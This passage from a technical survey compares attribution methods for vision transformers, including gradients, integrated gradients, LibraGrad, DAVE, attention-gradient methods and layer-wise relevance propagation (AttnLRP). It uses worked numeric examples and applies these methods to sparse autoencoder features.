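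The iERF specifies what to explain, and relevance propagation is one way to compute the explanation, so it makes no sense to ask which is more faithful. The three-patch example shows how much the choice of method matters. The target is the feature's strength of 1.43 at C, and each column of the table is a possible iERF.

| Patch | Gradient | Relevance, attention weights held constant | Fall in the target when the patch's number becomes 0 |
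|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient ranks C first because the residual connection would pass on any change in C at full strength, even though C currently holds nothing. The other two methods rank A first but differ on B. Setting B to 0 removes its content but also leaves more attention for A, which makes up for most of the loss.

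Evidence that one kind of iERF is faithful therefore does not necessarily apply to another. Kim and colleagues use SRD for convolutional networks and AttnLRP for vision transformers, on the grounds that AttnLRP gives faithful token scores. Their SRD results on VGG16 and ResNet50 are thus weak evidence that their transformer maps are faithful.

Kim and colleagues also need a general description of what a network represents. They pick one token from each image and store it with its iERF, whereas earlier researchers averaged the maps. They favour tokens that contributed more to the prediction, so that sky and grass don't dominate the collection. This gives 50,000 pairs per layer, which they can search for tokens with similar content.

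### Turning many channels into one score

A patch needs one score, but AttnLRP gives a separate score to each entry, or channel, of its token. Different ways of combining these scores can rank patches differently. In a two-channel example from Kim and colleagues, one source has relevance (1, −1) and the other has (0.4, 0.4). The table adds the l2-norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

| Way of combining | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
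|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sum of positive parts | 1 | 0.8 |
| l2-norm | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The signed sum ranks (0.4, 0.4) higher, while the other three rank (1, −1) higher.

The channels in this example belong to the target. We want to measure how much each source contributed to a whole vector, but relevance propagation doesn't determine how much each entry of the vector should count. Averaged plots have the same problem, which is one reason the methods for making them vary so much. *Learning 1D Causal Visual Representation with De-focus Attention Networks* (2024) instead computes gradients of the class token's length.

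SRD only partly avoids the problem, although Kim and colleagues argue that scoring whole vectors from the start avoids it. The inner product in the sharing ratio is itself a signed sum over channels, with each channel weighted by the target's value in that channel. This weighting is sensible, but others are possible. An SAE feature avoids the problem more completely because its activation is a single number and the encoder's weights already determine how much each channel counts.

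To get one score per input token, Kim and colleagues take the l2-norm over its channels. When the target is a single number, relevance propagation divides its value among the inputs, so a signed sum over a token's channels gives the token's net share. The l2-norm loses the sign, so (0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.4) both score 0.57, although one supports the feature and the other suppresses it. A patch whose contributions cancel out, such as (1, −1), can score higher than one that clearly supports the feature. The scores also no longer add up to the feature's activation. The norm also gives higher scores to relevance concentrated in a few channels. A total of 1 scores 1 if it is all in one channel, but 0.5 if it is spread evenly over four.

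The l2-norm can still be justified for showing which parts of the image were involved in the computation, since large contributions are a form of involvement even when they cancel out. With either the l2-norm or raw attention weights, it is harder to justify describing the highest-scoring patches as the cause of the activation, because some of those patches may have reduced it.

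## Gradients as a measure of evidence

Gradient methods treat a patch as evidence for a target if a small change in the patch would change the target. They need no special rules for attention, since backpropagation works through any differentiable network, and a basic map takes one backward pass. They also work well with SAE features. While a feature is active, its gradient with respect to its own token is the feature's row of the encoder matrix W, and backpropagation carries that row back to the image. Two features that fire at the same token have different rows, so they get different maps, whereas attention rollout cannot distinguish them.

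### Plain gradient and gradient×input

If f is the target and x_i is one input value, such as the red channel of one pixel, the plain gradient gives that value the score

∂f / ∂x_i

This ignores how much of the input is there. Gradient×input takes it into account by multiplying the two:

x_i × ∂f / ∂x_i

For a weighted sum such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, the scores are the two terms, and they add up to the output.

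In the three-patch example, where A, B and C hold 2, 1 and 0, the plain gradient ranked the empty patch C first. Gradient×input gives 1.60, 0.20 and 0, which puts A first, but these scores add up to 1.80, which exceeds the target of 1.43.

The extra 0.37 comes from the softmax, because the gradient includes each patch's effect on the attention weights. A's gradient of 0.80 is the sum of 0.57 through the value and 0.23 through the attention weights. If we kept only the value part, gradient×input would be 1.14, 0.29 and 0, for a total of 1.43.

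A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Gradient×input predicts that the target will fall by 1.60 when A is set to 0, but it actually falls by 0.93. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) argues more generally that the local approximations in gradient methods often fail to isolate what a patch's internal representation contributes.

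### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

One response is to average the gradient over several images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad_i = average over n noisy copies of ∂f / ∂x_i

The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), reports that averaging makes maps more visually coherent, and that training the network on noisy images helps too. Visual coherence is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. With modest noise, SmoothGrad would still rank C first in the example, because the residual connection adds 1 to C's gradient in every noisy copy.

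Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages along a path instead. The path is a straight line from a reference image x′, often black, to the real image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores add up to the target minus its value at the reference image. The proof applies the chain rule along the path, then integrates both sides from α = 0 to α = 1:

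d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

f(x) − f(x′) = sum over i of IG_i

In the example, the target is 0 at a reference of zero for every patch, so the IG scores add up to exactly 1.43.

| Patch | Number | Plain gradient | Gradient×input | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.14 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
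| Sum | | | 1.80 | 1.43 |

In this example, IG matches attention weight times value only because a patch's attention score is proportional to its value. In a real layer, IG would differ from this product because it also accounts for effects on the attention weights.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the image differs from the reference in one input value and the target differs too, that value gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this whenever a function levels off. For example, min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. IG gives x a score of 1, since the gradient is 1 for half of the path. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. Relevance propagation does not guarantee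 this, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes, because its rules apply to individual operations.

These axioms don't make IG the only reasonable method. Other researchers found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that it was unique in a certain sense. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms that each single out IG within a class of methods. One set requires, among other things, that the scores add up, that an input with no effect scores zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.

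IG still requires a choice of reference. If every patch in the reference image holds 1, the target there is 2, and the IG scores become 0.57 for A, 0 for B and −1.14 for C. B scores 0 because it matches the reference, and C now has the largest effect because it holds less than the reference does. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure effects relative to different references. Sarpong and Commey count the path as a further choice, since other versions of IG use adaptive paths or gradually remove blur from the image.

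IG also takes more computation than a plain gradient. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 steps as enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and each step needs its own backward pass.

### Why gradients are noisy in vision transformers

Gradient×input works better in older convolutional networks because they behave like weighted sums near any given image. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proved that the scores in such networks add up to the output if the layers' constant terms are also scored. This does not hold in transformers because they multiply and divide image-dependent quantities by one another.

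For a product a × b, the gradient with respect to a is b and the gradient with respect to b is a, so the gradient×input scores are both ab and add up to twice the output. For a quotient a/b, the scores are a/b and −a/b, which add up to zero. Attention multiplies weights by values, and GELU, the usual nonlinear function in the MLP, multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1. LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation, so doubling a token doesn't change its normalised version, and the gradient×input scores at LayerNorm's input add up to almost zero. A vision transformer normalises its tokens just before the classifier, so the scores for the final tokens add up to roughly zero whatever the class score is.

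Sensitivity to these multipliers can also outweigh the rest of the gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by 1 + 0.01 × sin(1000x). The multiplier stays within 1% of 1, so the output stays close to x, but near x = 1 the derivative swings between about −9 and 11. A map built from such derivatives would change completely between two images that look the same to a person and produce nearly the same output.

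The patch grid adds a visible pattern to gradient maps. Backpropagation turns each token's gradient into pixel scores using the same learned matrix that made the tokens, so the matrix's patterns recur in every patch. Scores can also jump at patch borders where nothing in the image changes.

### Repairing the gradient

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass. It treats attention weights, LayerNorm's divisor and GELU's gate as constants. Where a newer MLP multiplies two learned branches together, LibraGrad halves the gradient through each. The scores and the constant terms then add up to the output again. In the three-patch example, the patches score 1.14, 0.29 and 0.

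Mehri and colleagues tested the repair by removing patches in order of importance and scoring each method by how far accuracy fell, with higher scores for better maps. Averaged over four datasets, a random order scored 26.9. The repair raised FullGrad+, which combines gradient×input scores from every layer and from the constant terms, from 48.1 to 62.8. Gradient×input computed only at the image rose just from 37.0 to 38.1, and on X-rays it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. So the paper overstates the gains when it calls them universal. The repair seems to help most when a method also uses gradients from deeper layers.

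Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from a similar repair and then address the noise and the grid. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the image, applied to the layer's input X, plus a constant B:

F(X) = L(X) X + B

For attention, L(X) combines the attention weights with the value and output matrices. The product rule splits the layer's derivative into two parts:

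derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L) X

Wróbel and colleagues call L(X) the effective transformation because it is the transformation the layer applied to this input. The other term, operator variation, describes how L changes with the input. DAVE drops this second term and multiplies the effective transformations of all the layers together. In practice, this takes one forward and one backward pass with the attention weights, divisors and gates held constant. For a standard vision transformer, the result at this stage is essentially LibraGrad's gradient.

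Next, DAVE rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, computes the effective transformation for the rotated image, and rotates the resulting map back. This realigns the objects but not the patch grid, which stayed fixed while the image turned. Averaging over many rotations therefore keeps evidence that follows the objects and blurs the grid. DAVE also adds a little noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does. Finally, it multiplies the averaged map by the original image. The experiments used 50 copies per image, beyond which the results stopped improving.

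DAVE located labelled objects better than competing methods in most of the published comparisons, but dropping operator variation removes a patch's effect on the attention weights, which is part of how the network works. In a product a × b, the factor held constant gets no credit and the other gets all of it. The scores from LibraGrad and DAVE therefore depend on which factor one treats as the operator, so neither method is implementation invariant. Averaging over rotations restores some of the variation in L(X), but only as an average over nearby images. The averaged scores also may not add up to the target for the original image.

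Rotation is another problem for SAE features. Wróbel and colleagues chose the range of angles because class probabilities changed little within it, but a feature's activation at one token may change a lot. A 20-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 35 pixels, or more than two patches. This would move the content that activated the feature to a different token, so anyone using DAVE for an effective receptive field would have to follow the feature across tokens or use much smaller rotations.

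### Weighting attention by its gradient

Other methods apply gradients to the attention weights instead of the pixels. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a widely used version that later papers call TransMM. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the target's gradient with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the heads:

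Ā = average over heads of (A × ∂f/∂A)⁺

It then combines the layers, starting from the identity matrix R = I and updating it at each layer:

R ← R + Ā R

For a class score, the map is the class token's row of R.

In the three-patch example, the gradient of the target with respect to a patch's attention weight is that patch's value. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives 1.14, 0.29 and 0, so the gradient supplies the values that rollout leaves out. The identity matrix then adds 1 to C for the residual connection. The final scores are 1.14, 0.29 and 1.00, so the empty patch C still ranks above B. Because the method removes negative results within each head, a patch that supports the target in one head and opposes it more strongly in another also gets a positive score.

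*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. For each layer, it averages that layer's tokens, applies the model's classifier to the average, and computes the gradient of the resulting class score with respect to the layer's attention weights. It keeps the positive gradients and averages them over heads, tokens and layers. Because it doesn't multiply matrices across layers, it is faster than the method of Chefer and colleagues, processing 96 images per second on a Base-size model compared with 21.

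The gradient alone measures how much the target would rise if a patch received more attention, regardless of how much it received. In the example, A and B would score 2 and 1, although A contributes four times as much. LeGrad can therefore give a high score to a patch that the model almost ignored, if the patch's value vector points in a direction that would raise the target.

The more recent *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) weights the heads separately for each image and selects which layers to combine by measuring faithfulness on validation images.

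### Using gradients of sparse autoencoder features

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) extends TransMM with SAE features. The method still explains a class score, using features to do so, whereas an effective receptive field explains a feature.

For each patch token in a chosen layer, let g be the gradient of the class score with respect to the token, f_k the strength of feature k, and d_k the direction that the decoder adds to the token when feature k is active. The patch's score is

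s = sum over k of (g · d_k) × f_k

This is gradient×input with features as the inputs. A feature counts if it is active and the class score is sensitive to it. Šula subtracts the median score over the image's patches and divides by a measure of spread. He then converts the result to a gate between 1/c and c, where c is a chosen limit such as 10. A typical patch gets a gate of 1. Each patch's gate multiplies TransMM's weighted attention to that patch before the usual update.

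Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The SaCo measure, which ranges from −1 to 1, replaces groups of patches separately and checks whether groups with higher scores have larger effects. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches and correlates their total scores with the change in the class score. As a control, Šula randomly reassigned the decoder directions among the features.

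| Images | Measure | TransMM | With feature gates | With shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

All six improvements over TransMM were statistically significant. On a third test, which removes patches in order of importance, the gains were smaller (2 to 11%) and not significant for endoscopy. Feature strengths alone helped a little and gradients alone usually didn't help, so the product of the two matters.

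The control, which shuffles the decoder directions, doesn't establish Šula's conclusion that the gains depend on the meaning of the features. The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a later workshop paper with Lukasiewicz and Menzat, shows that summing over the features first turns the score into g · x̂, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the token without its constant term. The patch's score is therefore almost the same as ordinary gradient×input on the token, differing mainly by the reconstruction error. Shuffling ruins the reconstruction as well as the features' meaning, so any method that used roughly the right token vector might beat the shuffled version. Gradient×input on the original token, the workshop paper's "Direct" baseline, is the fairer comparison. The features' clearer advantage is that they break the score into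 parts that a person can inspect.

Those parts are not always easy to interpret. In the chest X-ray model, the workshop paper's autoencoders had 1,036 to 1,401 active features per token in the layers it used, more than the 768 numbers in the token itself. For ImageNet, the layers used also changed between the two versions, from 5, 6 and 10 to 3, 4 and 9.

Individual cases show both the appeal and the risk of the method. A feature that responds to faces reduced the scores of faces in pictures labelled "academic gown", and another did the same for watermarks. But a fur feature suppressed a giant panda's fur, and a feather feature suppressed the bodies of vultures and bald eagles, so the gates made those maps less faithful even though the features were recognisable.

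## Layer-wise relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for convolutional networks in 2015, is built on the requirement that the scores add up to the target's value, whereas repairs such as LibraGrad start with a gradient and change it to meet that requirement. LRP treats the target's value as an amount of "relevance" and works back to the image, dividing the relevance among the inputs of each operation.

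Layer-wise relevance propagation works one operation at a time because a single addition or multiplication has only a few sensible splits, whereas there is no direct way to split a whole network's output among 196 patches. If no step creates or loses relevance, the final scores add up to the target, and we can read each one as a patch's share. However, some operations in a transformer have two or three sensible splits, which lead to different maps.

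### Linear layers

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

z_j = sum over i of w_ji x_i + b_j

Input i adds the term w_ji x_i to output j. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each output, R_j, in proportion to these terms:

R_i = sum over j of (w_ji x_i) / (z_j + ε) × R_j

The sum runs over the outputs because an input usually feeds several of them. The tiny number ε has the same sign as z_j and prevents division by zero.

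To check that the rule conserves relevance, leave out b_j and ε, add up the scores of all inputs, and exchange the order of the two sums:

sum over i of R_i = sum over j of (R_j / z_j) × (sum over i of w_ji x_i) = sum over j of R_j

The last step works because the inner sum is z_j. With a constant term b_j, the inner sum is z_j − b_j, so the constant takes the fraction b_j / z_j of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input scores therefore match the target exactly only when all constants are zero, and that setting them to zero is a good way to check an implementation.

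Functions that act on each number separately, such as ReLU and GELU, have one input per output, so each input receives all of its output's relevance.

The epsilon rule produces large scores when terms cancel. Suppose terms of 3 and −2 add up to an output of 1, which has relevance 1. The inputs then receive 3 and −2, both bigger than the amount to be divided. Over many layers this makes maps noisy. The gamma rule reduces the problem by giving extra weight to positive terms. If t_ij is the term w_ji x_i and t⁺ is t with negative values set to zero, the rule for a positive output is

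R_i = sum over j of (t_ij + γ t_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ × sum over k of t_kj⁺) × R_j

For a negative output, it gives the extra weight to the negative terms. The z+ rule uses only the positive terms, and the formula above approaches this rule as γ grows.

| Rule | Input with term 3 | Input with term −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 3 | −2 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, so we can't use conservation to choose the best rule. The z+ rule gives the least noisy map but doesn't show the input that reduced the output.

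Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, found that the epsilon rule produced noisy maps for vision transformers but no visible noise for language models. They therefore apply the gamma rule to a vision transformer's convolutional and MLP layers. The best γ depends on the model and the dataset. Arras and colleagues criticise integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for having settings that users usually can't tune because they don't know the correct map, and the same criticism applies to γ.

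### Where a transformer breaks the rules

Four operations in a transformer cause problems for layer-wise relevance propagation. The first is the product of attention weights and values. Both factors depend on the image, and applying the epsilon rule to each in turn doubles the total relevance, as gradient×input does.

The softmax is a problem for LRP because each attention weight is still 1/N when all N scores are zero, which acts like a hidden constant term. Some earlier versions of LRP passed each weight's relevance straight to its score, or spread the constant's share evenly over the scores. Either way, a score of exactly zero can receive relevance, and the next step back then divides by that zero. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2, Achtibat and colleagues found that both versions produced relevance values of up to about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while more stable rules kept them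 between −4 and 4.

LayerNorm is a problem because gradient×input scores almost vanish there. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive how much survives:

sum of input scores = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) × sum of output scores

Var is the variance of the token's entries, and ε is now the small constant that LayerNorm adds to this variance. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance passes through.

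The epsilon rule applies to residual additions, but the two terms being added can nearly cancel. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that the relevance scores can then become very large, even though their total is preserved. If a token's value is 1,000 and the block adds −999, a relevance of 1 is split into 1,000 for the skip connection and −999 for the block.

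Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance assigned to the two terms so that neither term's total is negative or exceeds the incoming relevance. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to an atmospheric model built on Swin, splits the relevance equally between the terms. The table shows the results of these rules for terms of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, when the incoming relevance is also 2.

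| Rule for an addition | Term of 3 | Term of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (epsilon) | 3 | −1 |
| Rescaled | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 |

The two safer rules assign positive relevance to a term that lowered the result. The equal split also assigns half the relevance to a term that is zero. In the three-patch example, where A, B and C hold 2, 1 and 0 and the target at C is 1.43, the equal split would assign 0.71 to C's own content, which is zero. The calculations below use the epsilon rule because it assigns no relevance to that content.

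### Combining relevance with attention gradients

Earlier work had used LRP to compare attention heads without carrying the relevance back to the input. Chefer and colleagues propagate relevance through every layer, but build the final map only from the relevance of the attention weights. They start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. In linear layers they keep only the nonnegative terms, much like the z+ rule. Propagating through a product doubles the total relevance, so they rescale the relevance of both inputs, as they also do at additions.

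Each attention matrix A then has a matrix of relevance scores, R_A. The remaining steps are those of TransMM, with these scores in place of the attention weights. If f is the class score, each layer gives

Ā = I + average over heads of (∂f/∂A × R_A)⁺

The map is the class token's row of the product of these matrices over all layers.

In the three-patch example, a relevance of 1 reaches the attention product. Half of it goes to the values and half to the attention weights, where A's weight gets 0.4, B's gets 0.1 and C's gets 0. The gradients with respect to these weights are the values 2, 1 and 0, so multiplying gradient by relevance gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0. As in TransMM, the identity matrix then adds 1 to C, which ranks C first even though it is the empty patch.

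The method also scores A eight times as high as B, although A contributed only four times as much. This happens because a patch's value counts twice, through the relevance and through the gradient. Achtibat and colleagues similarly object that the scores approximate an average of squared relevance and are no longer shares of the target. The relevance may not have helped much either. The same three researchers replaced it with plain attention weights in TransMM, and Achtibat and colleagues report that this made maps more faithful for layers in which one set of tokens attends to another.

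### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues first worked out why gradient×input fails to conserve relevance in attention. The excess depends on the attention-weighted covariance between the attention scores and the tokens. This covariance counts twice, once through the keys and once through the queries, because the scores depend on both. In the three-patch example the query is constant, so the covariance counts only once. It equals 0.37, the difference between gradient×input's total of 1.80 and the target of 1.43.

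Their solution is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The attention step then becomes a linear layer, and the epsilon rule applies. If a_ij is the weight that output token j gives to input token i, v_i is the value and o_j is the output, the value-path rule (CP-LRP) is

R(v_i) = sum over j of (a_ij v_i) / o_j × R(o_j)

The queries and keys get nothing. Ali and colleagues do the same with LayerNorm's divisor. What remains is subtracting the mean, which is linear. For a token with N entries, this gives

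R(x_i) = sum over j of x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − mean) × R(y_j)

Here x_i is an entry before LayerNorm, y_j is an entry after it, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The divisor appears in both the numerator and denominator, so it cancels.

In the example, the residual addition sends all 1.43 of the relevance to the attention output, because C's own content is zero. The rule then divides this relevance in proportion to attention weight times value, giving scores of 1.14, 0.29 and 0, which add up to 1.43.

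Integrated gradients gave the same scores only because each patch's number serves as both key and value. On the path from zero, every patch holds α times its final number. The gradient for patch i at that point happens to equal

d/dα (α × attention weight of i at α)

so its average over the path is simply the patch's final attention weight.

Ali and colleagues tested the rule on text, molecules, and images of handwritten digits that they had turned into graphs. They did not test it on vision transformers that divide photographs into patches.

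### Passing relevance through the softmax

The value-path rule ignores queries and keys, so it leaves out how the network computes its attention weights. AttnLRP includes this computation. Achtibat and colleagues derive its rules by using a Taylor expansion to approximate each operation as a linear function plus a constant. They then choose, for each operation, how to handle the constant's share of the relevance.

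For a product of two factors, the linear part gives each factor credit for the whole product, so the constant must cancel one of the two. Spreading the constant evenly leaves each factor with half:

R(a) = R(v) = ½ R(a × v)

Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors, lead to the same answer. With a reference of zero, the product is zero until both factors are present, so neither deserves more than the other. Combining this with the epsilon rule for the sum over tokens gives the relevance of one attention weight:

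R(a_ij) = sum over p of (a_ij v_ip) / (2 o_jp + ε) × R(o_jp)

Here p runs over the entries of the value vector. The formula for a value is the same, except that it sums over the output tokens j.

For the softmax, the expansion is around the actual scores. Let x_i be a score and s_i the attention weight it produces. Raising x_i by a little changes s_i at the rate s_i(1 − s_i) and every other weight s_j at the rate −s_i s_j. Score i therefore receives (1 − s_i) x_i R(s_i) from its own weight and −s_i x_i R(s_j) from each of the others, which add up to

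R(x_i) = x_i × (R(s_i) − s_i × sum over j of R(s_j))

A positive score has positive relevance if its attention weight received more than its proportional share of the relevance. The constant term absorbs the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because the softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero.

For LayerNorm they expand around a token of zeros, where the entries no longer affect one another through the divisor. Each entry passes its relevance back unchanged:

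R(x_i) = R(y_i)

This applies only to the division. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned scale are linear operations, so they follow the epsilon rule, and the result is the same as holding the divisor constant.

The example takes three steps. We keep the query constant and treat each score as a linear function of the patch's number, so that all of a score's relevance reaches the patch.

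1. The terms are 1.14, 0.29 and 0. Half of each goes to the value, which gives 0.57, 0.14 and 0. The attention weights receive the same amounts, for a total of 0.71.
2. The scores are the patches' numbers times the natural logarithm of 2, or 1.39, 0.69 and 0. For A, the softmax rule gives 1.39 × (0.57 − 0.57 × 0.71) = 0.23. For B, it gives 0.69 × (0.14 − 0.29 × 0.71) = −0.04. C gets 0 because its score is 0.
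3. Adding the two paths gives 0.80 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C.

These add up to 0.90, and the softmax's constant absorbs the other 0.53. B's score path is negative because B drew attention away from A, which contributes more to the output per unit of attention.

The scores are also exactly half of those from gradient×input, which were 1.60, 0.20 and 0. In a single attention step, halving the product halves every score, so AttnLRP and gradient×input produce the same map up to scale. They differ in a full network because AttnLRP also changes LayerNorm and the MLP, and because the halving happens at every attention block but not along residual connections. Evidence that moved through three attention blocks keeps only an eighth of the relevance that the value-path rule would give it by the same route, though some of the rest may return to the same patches through queries and keys. This reduction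 could matter because an effective receptive field is meant to find evidence that has moved.

It isn't clear that sending relevance through the softmax always improves the map. Arras and colleagues compared the rules on sentences where a language model must choose a singular or plural verb, so the verb's subject should matter most. In Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with the value-path rule. In GPT-2 small, the value-path rule did better, with 74% against 71% for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. For standard vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found that the two rules were almost equally faithful once both used the gamma rule. They suggest skipping the softmax when speed matters.

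### A patch that takes attention away

The choice matters more when keys and values differ. Suppose A, B and C still have the values 2, 1 and 0, but separate key numbers of 0, 0 and 2 determine their attention weights. C now gets two-thirds of the attention, but its value is 0, so the target is only 0.50. If C's key number were also 0, the target would be 1.00.

| Patch | Value | Key number | Attention weight | Value-path rule | AttnLRP | IG from zero |
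|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4/6 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | | | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The value-path rule's scores sum exactly to the target, but they don't reflect that C halved it. AttnLRP and integrated gradients both give C a negative score. However, AttnLRP's scores sum to 0.02, which is almost unrelated to the target. This is awkward for a method based on dividing up the target's value, though whether the total matters is disputed.

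Kim and colleagues take the l2-norm over a token's channels, which loses the sign. In this example, if the value and the key number are the two channels, the norms are 0.17 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.23 for C, so C would be the brightest part of the feature's effective receptive field even though it suppressed the feature.

### Running the rules as a modified gradient

LRP does not need a separate backward procedure. Suppose each output of a linear layer has relevance R_j = z_j g_j, where g_j is the gradient of the target with respect to z_j. With ε set to zero, the epsilon rule gives

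R_i = sum over j of (w_ji x_i / z_j) × z_j g_j = x_i × (sum over j of w_ji g_j)

By the chain rule, the last sum is the gradient with respect to x_i. The epsilon rule is therefore gradient×input, with no division to stabilise.

The other rules require changes to the backward pass. The software computes the usual output but marks part of the calculation as constant, so no gradient flows through it. Ali and colleagues used this method for attention and LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and collected proofs for all the operations in the table.

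| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, epsilon rule | Nothing |
| GELU | The ratio of output to input |
| LayerNorm | The divisor |
| Attention times values, value-path rule | The attention weights |
| Attention times values, AttnLRP | Half of the product |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | Nothing |

To hold half of a product constant, the software writes it as ½ab + ½ab and blocks the gradient through the second term, so both factors get half their usual gradient. It implements the z+ rule in the same way, by writing the output as the sum of its positive terms multiplied by a ratio that is held constant and restores the original value.

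This means that gradient methods and relevance propagation differ less than their names suggest. With the epsilon rule, the value-path method holds the same things constant as LibraGrad. *Playing the network backward* (2026) likewise groups the value-path method with DAVE. Differences between "gradients" and "LRP" in a comparison may therefore come from the gamma rule, or from the layer at which each method multiplies by the input.

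Layer-wise relevance propagation takes about as much compute as one gradient, which requires a forward pass and a backward pass. By comparison, removing each of 196 patches in turn takes 196 forward passes. To save memory, software can discard most intermediate results and recompute them. This adds a second forward pass, but memory use then grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

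### Starting from a sparse autoencoder feature

These rules can propagate relevance from targets other than class scores. To explain an SAE feature, one runs the image through the network up to the autoencoder's layer and picks the token where the feature fires. The starting relevance is the feature's activation at that token and zero for every other feature and token. The calculation does not use the network's later layers or the autoencoder's decoder. Han and colleagues use AttnLRP this way.

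The first step goes back through the encoder, which computes ReLU(W(h − b)). The ReLU passes the relevance on unchanged. If W_kn is the weight that feature k gives to entry n of the token h, the epsilon rule gives that entry

R(h_n) = W_kn h_n

For example, let the token be (3, 1), the feature's weights (1, −1) and the offset b (1, 0). The feature's strength is 1 × (3 − 1) − 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The token's entries receive relevance 3 and −1, and the offset receives the remaining −1. The token starts with a total relevance of 2, although the feature's strength is 1. One could instead treat h − b as the input, which would give the entries 2 and −1. Papers that report effective receptive fields should state which version they used, since a large offset could change the map.

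Relevance spreads from the starting token to others through the attention blocks until it reaches the patches. Some of it ends up in vectors that don't come from the image, such as the class token's learned starting vector and the position vectors. A feature on the class token needs no special treatment, since the token's lack of an image position matters only for activation maps.

Each map covers one feature at one token in one image, and Han and colleagues list the need for a forward and backward pass per feature as a limitation. This takes little compute for a few features, but explaining 24,576 features on 20 images each would take nearly half a million backward passes.

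Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the same idea on single neurons in Phi-1.5, a language model. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most, then used AttnLRP to find which words were responsible. One neuron responded to words about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model completed "Ice bears live in the" with a candy store instead of the Arctic. This is good evidence of how the neurons affect the output, but it doesn't test whether AttnLRP picked the right words. Testing that would require changing the words and measuring the neuron's activation.

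### Software and newer architectures

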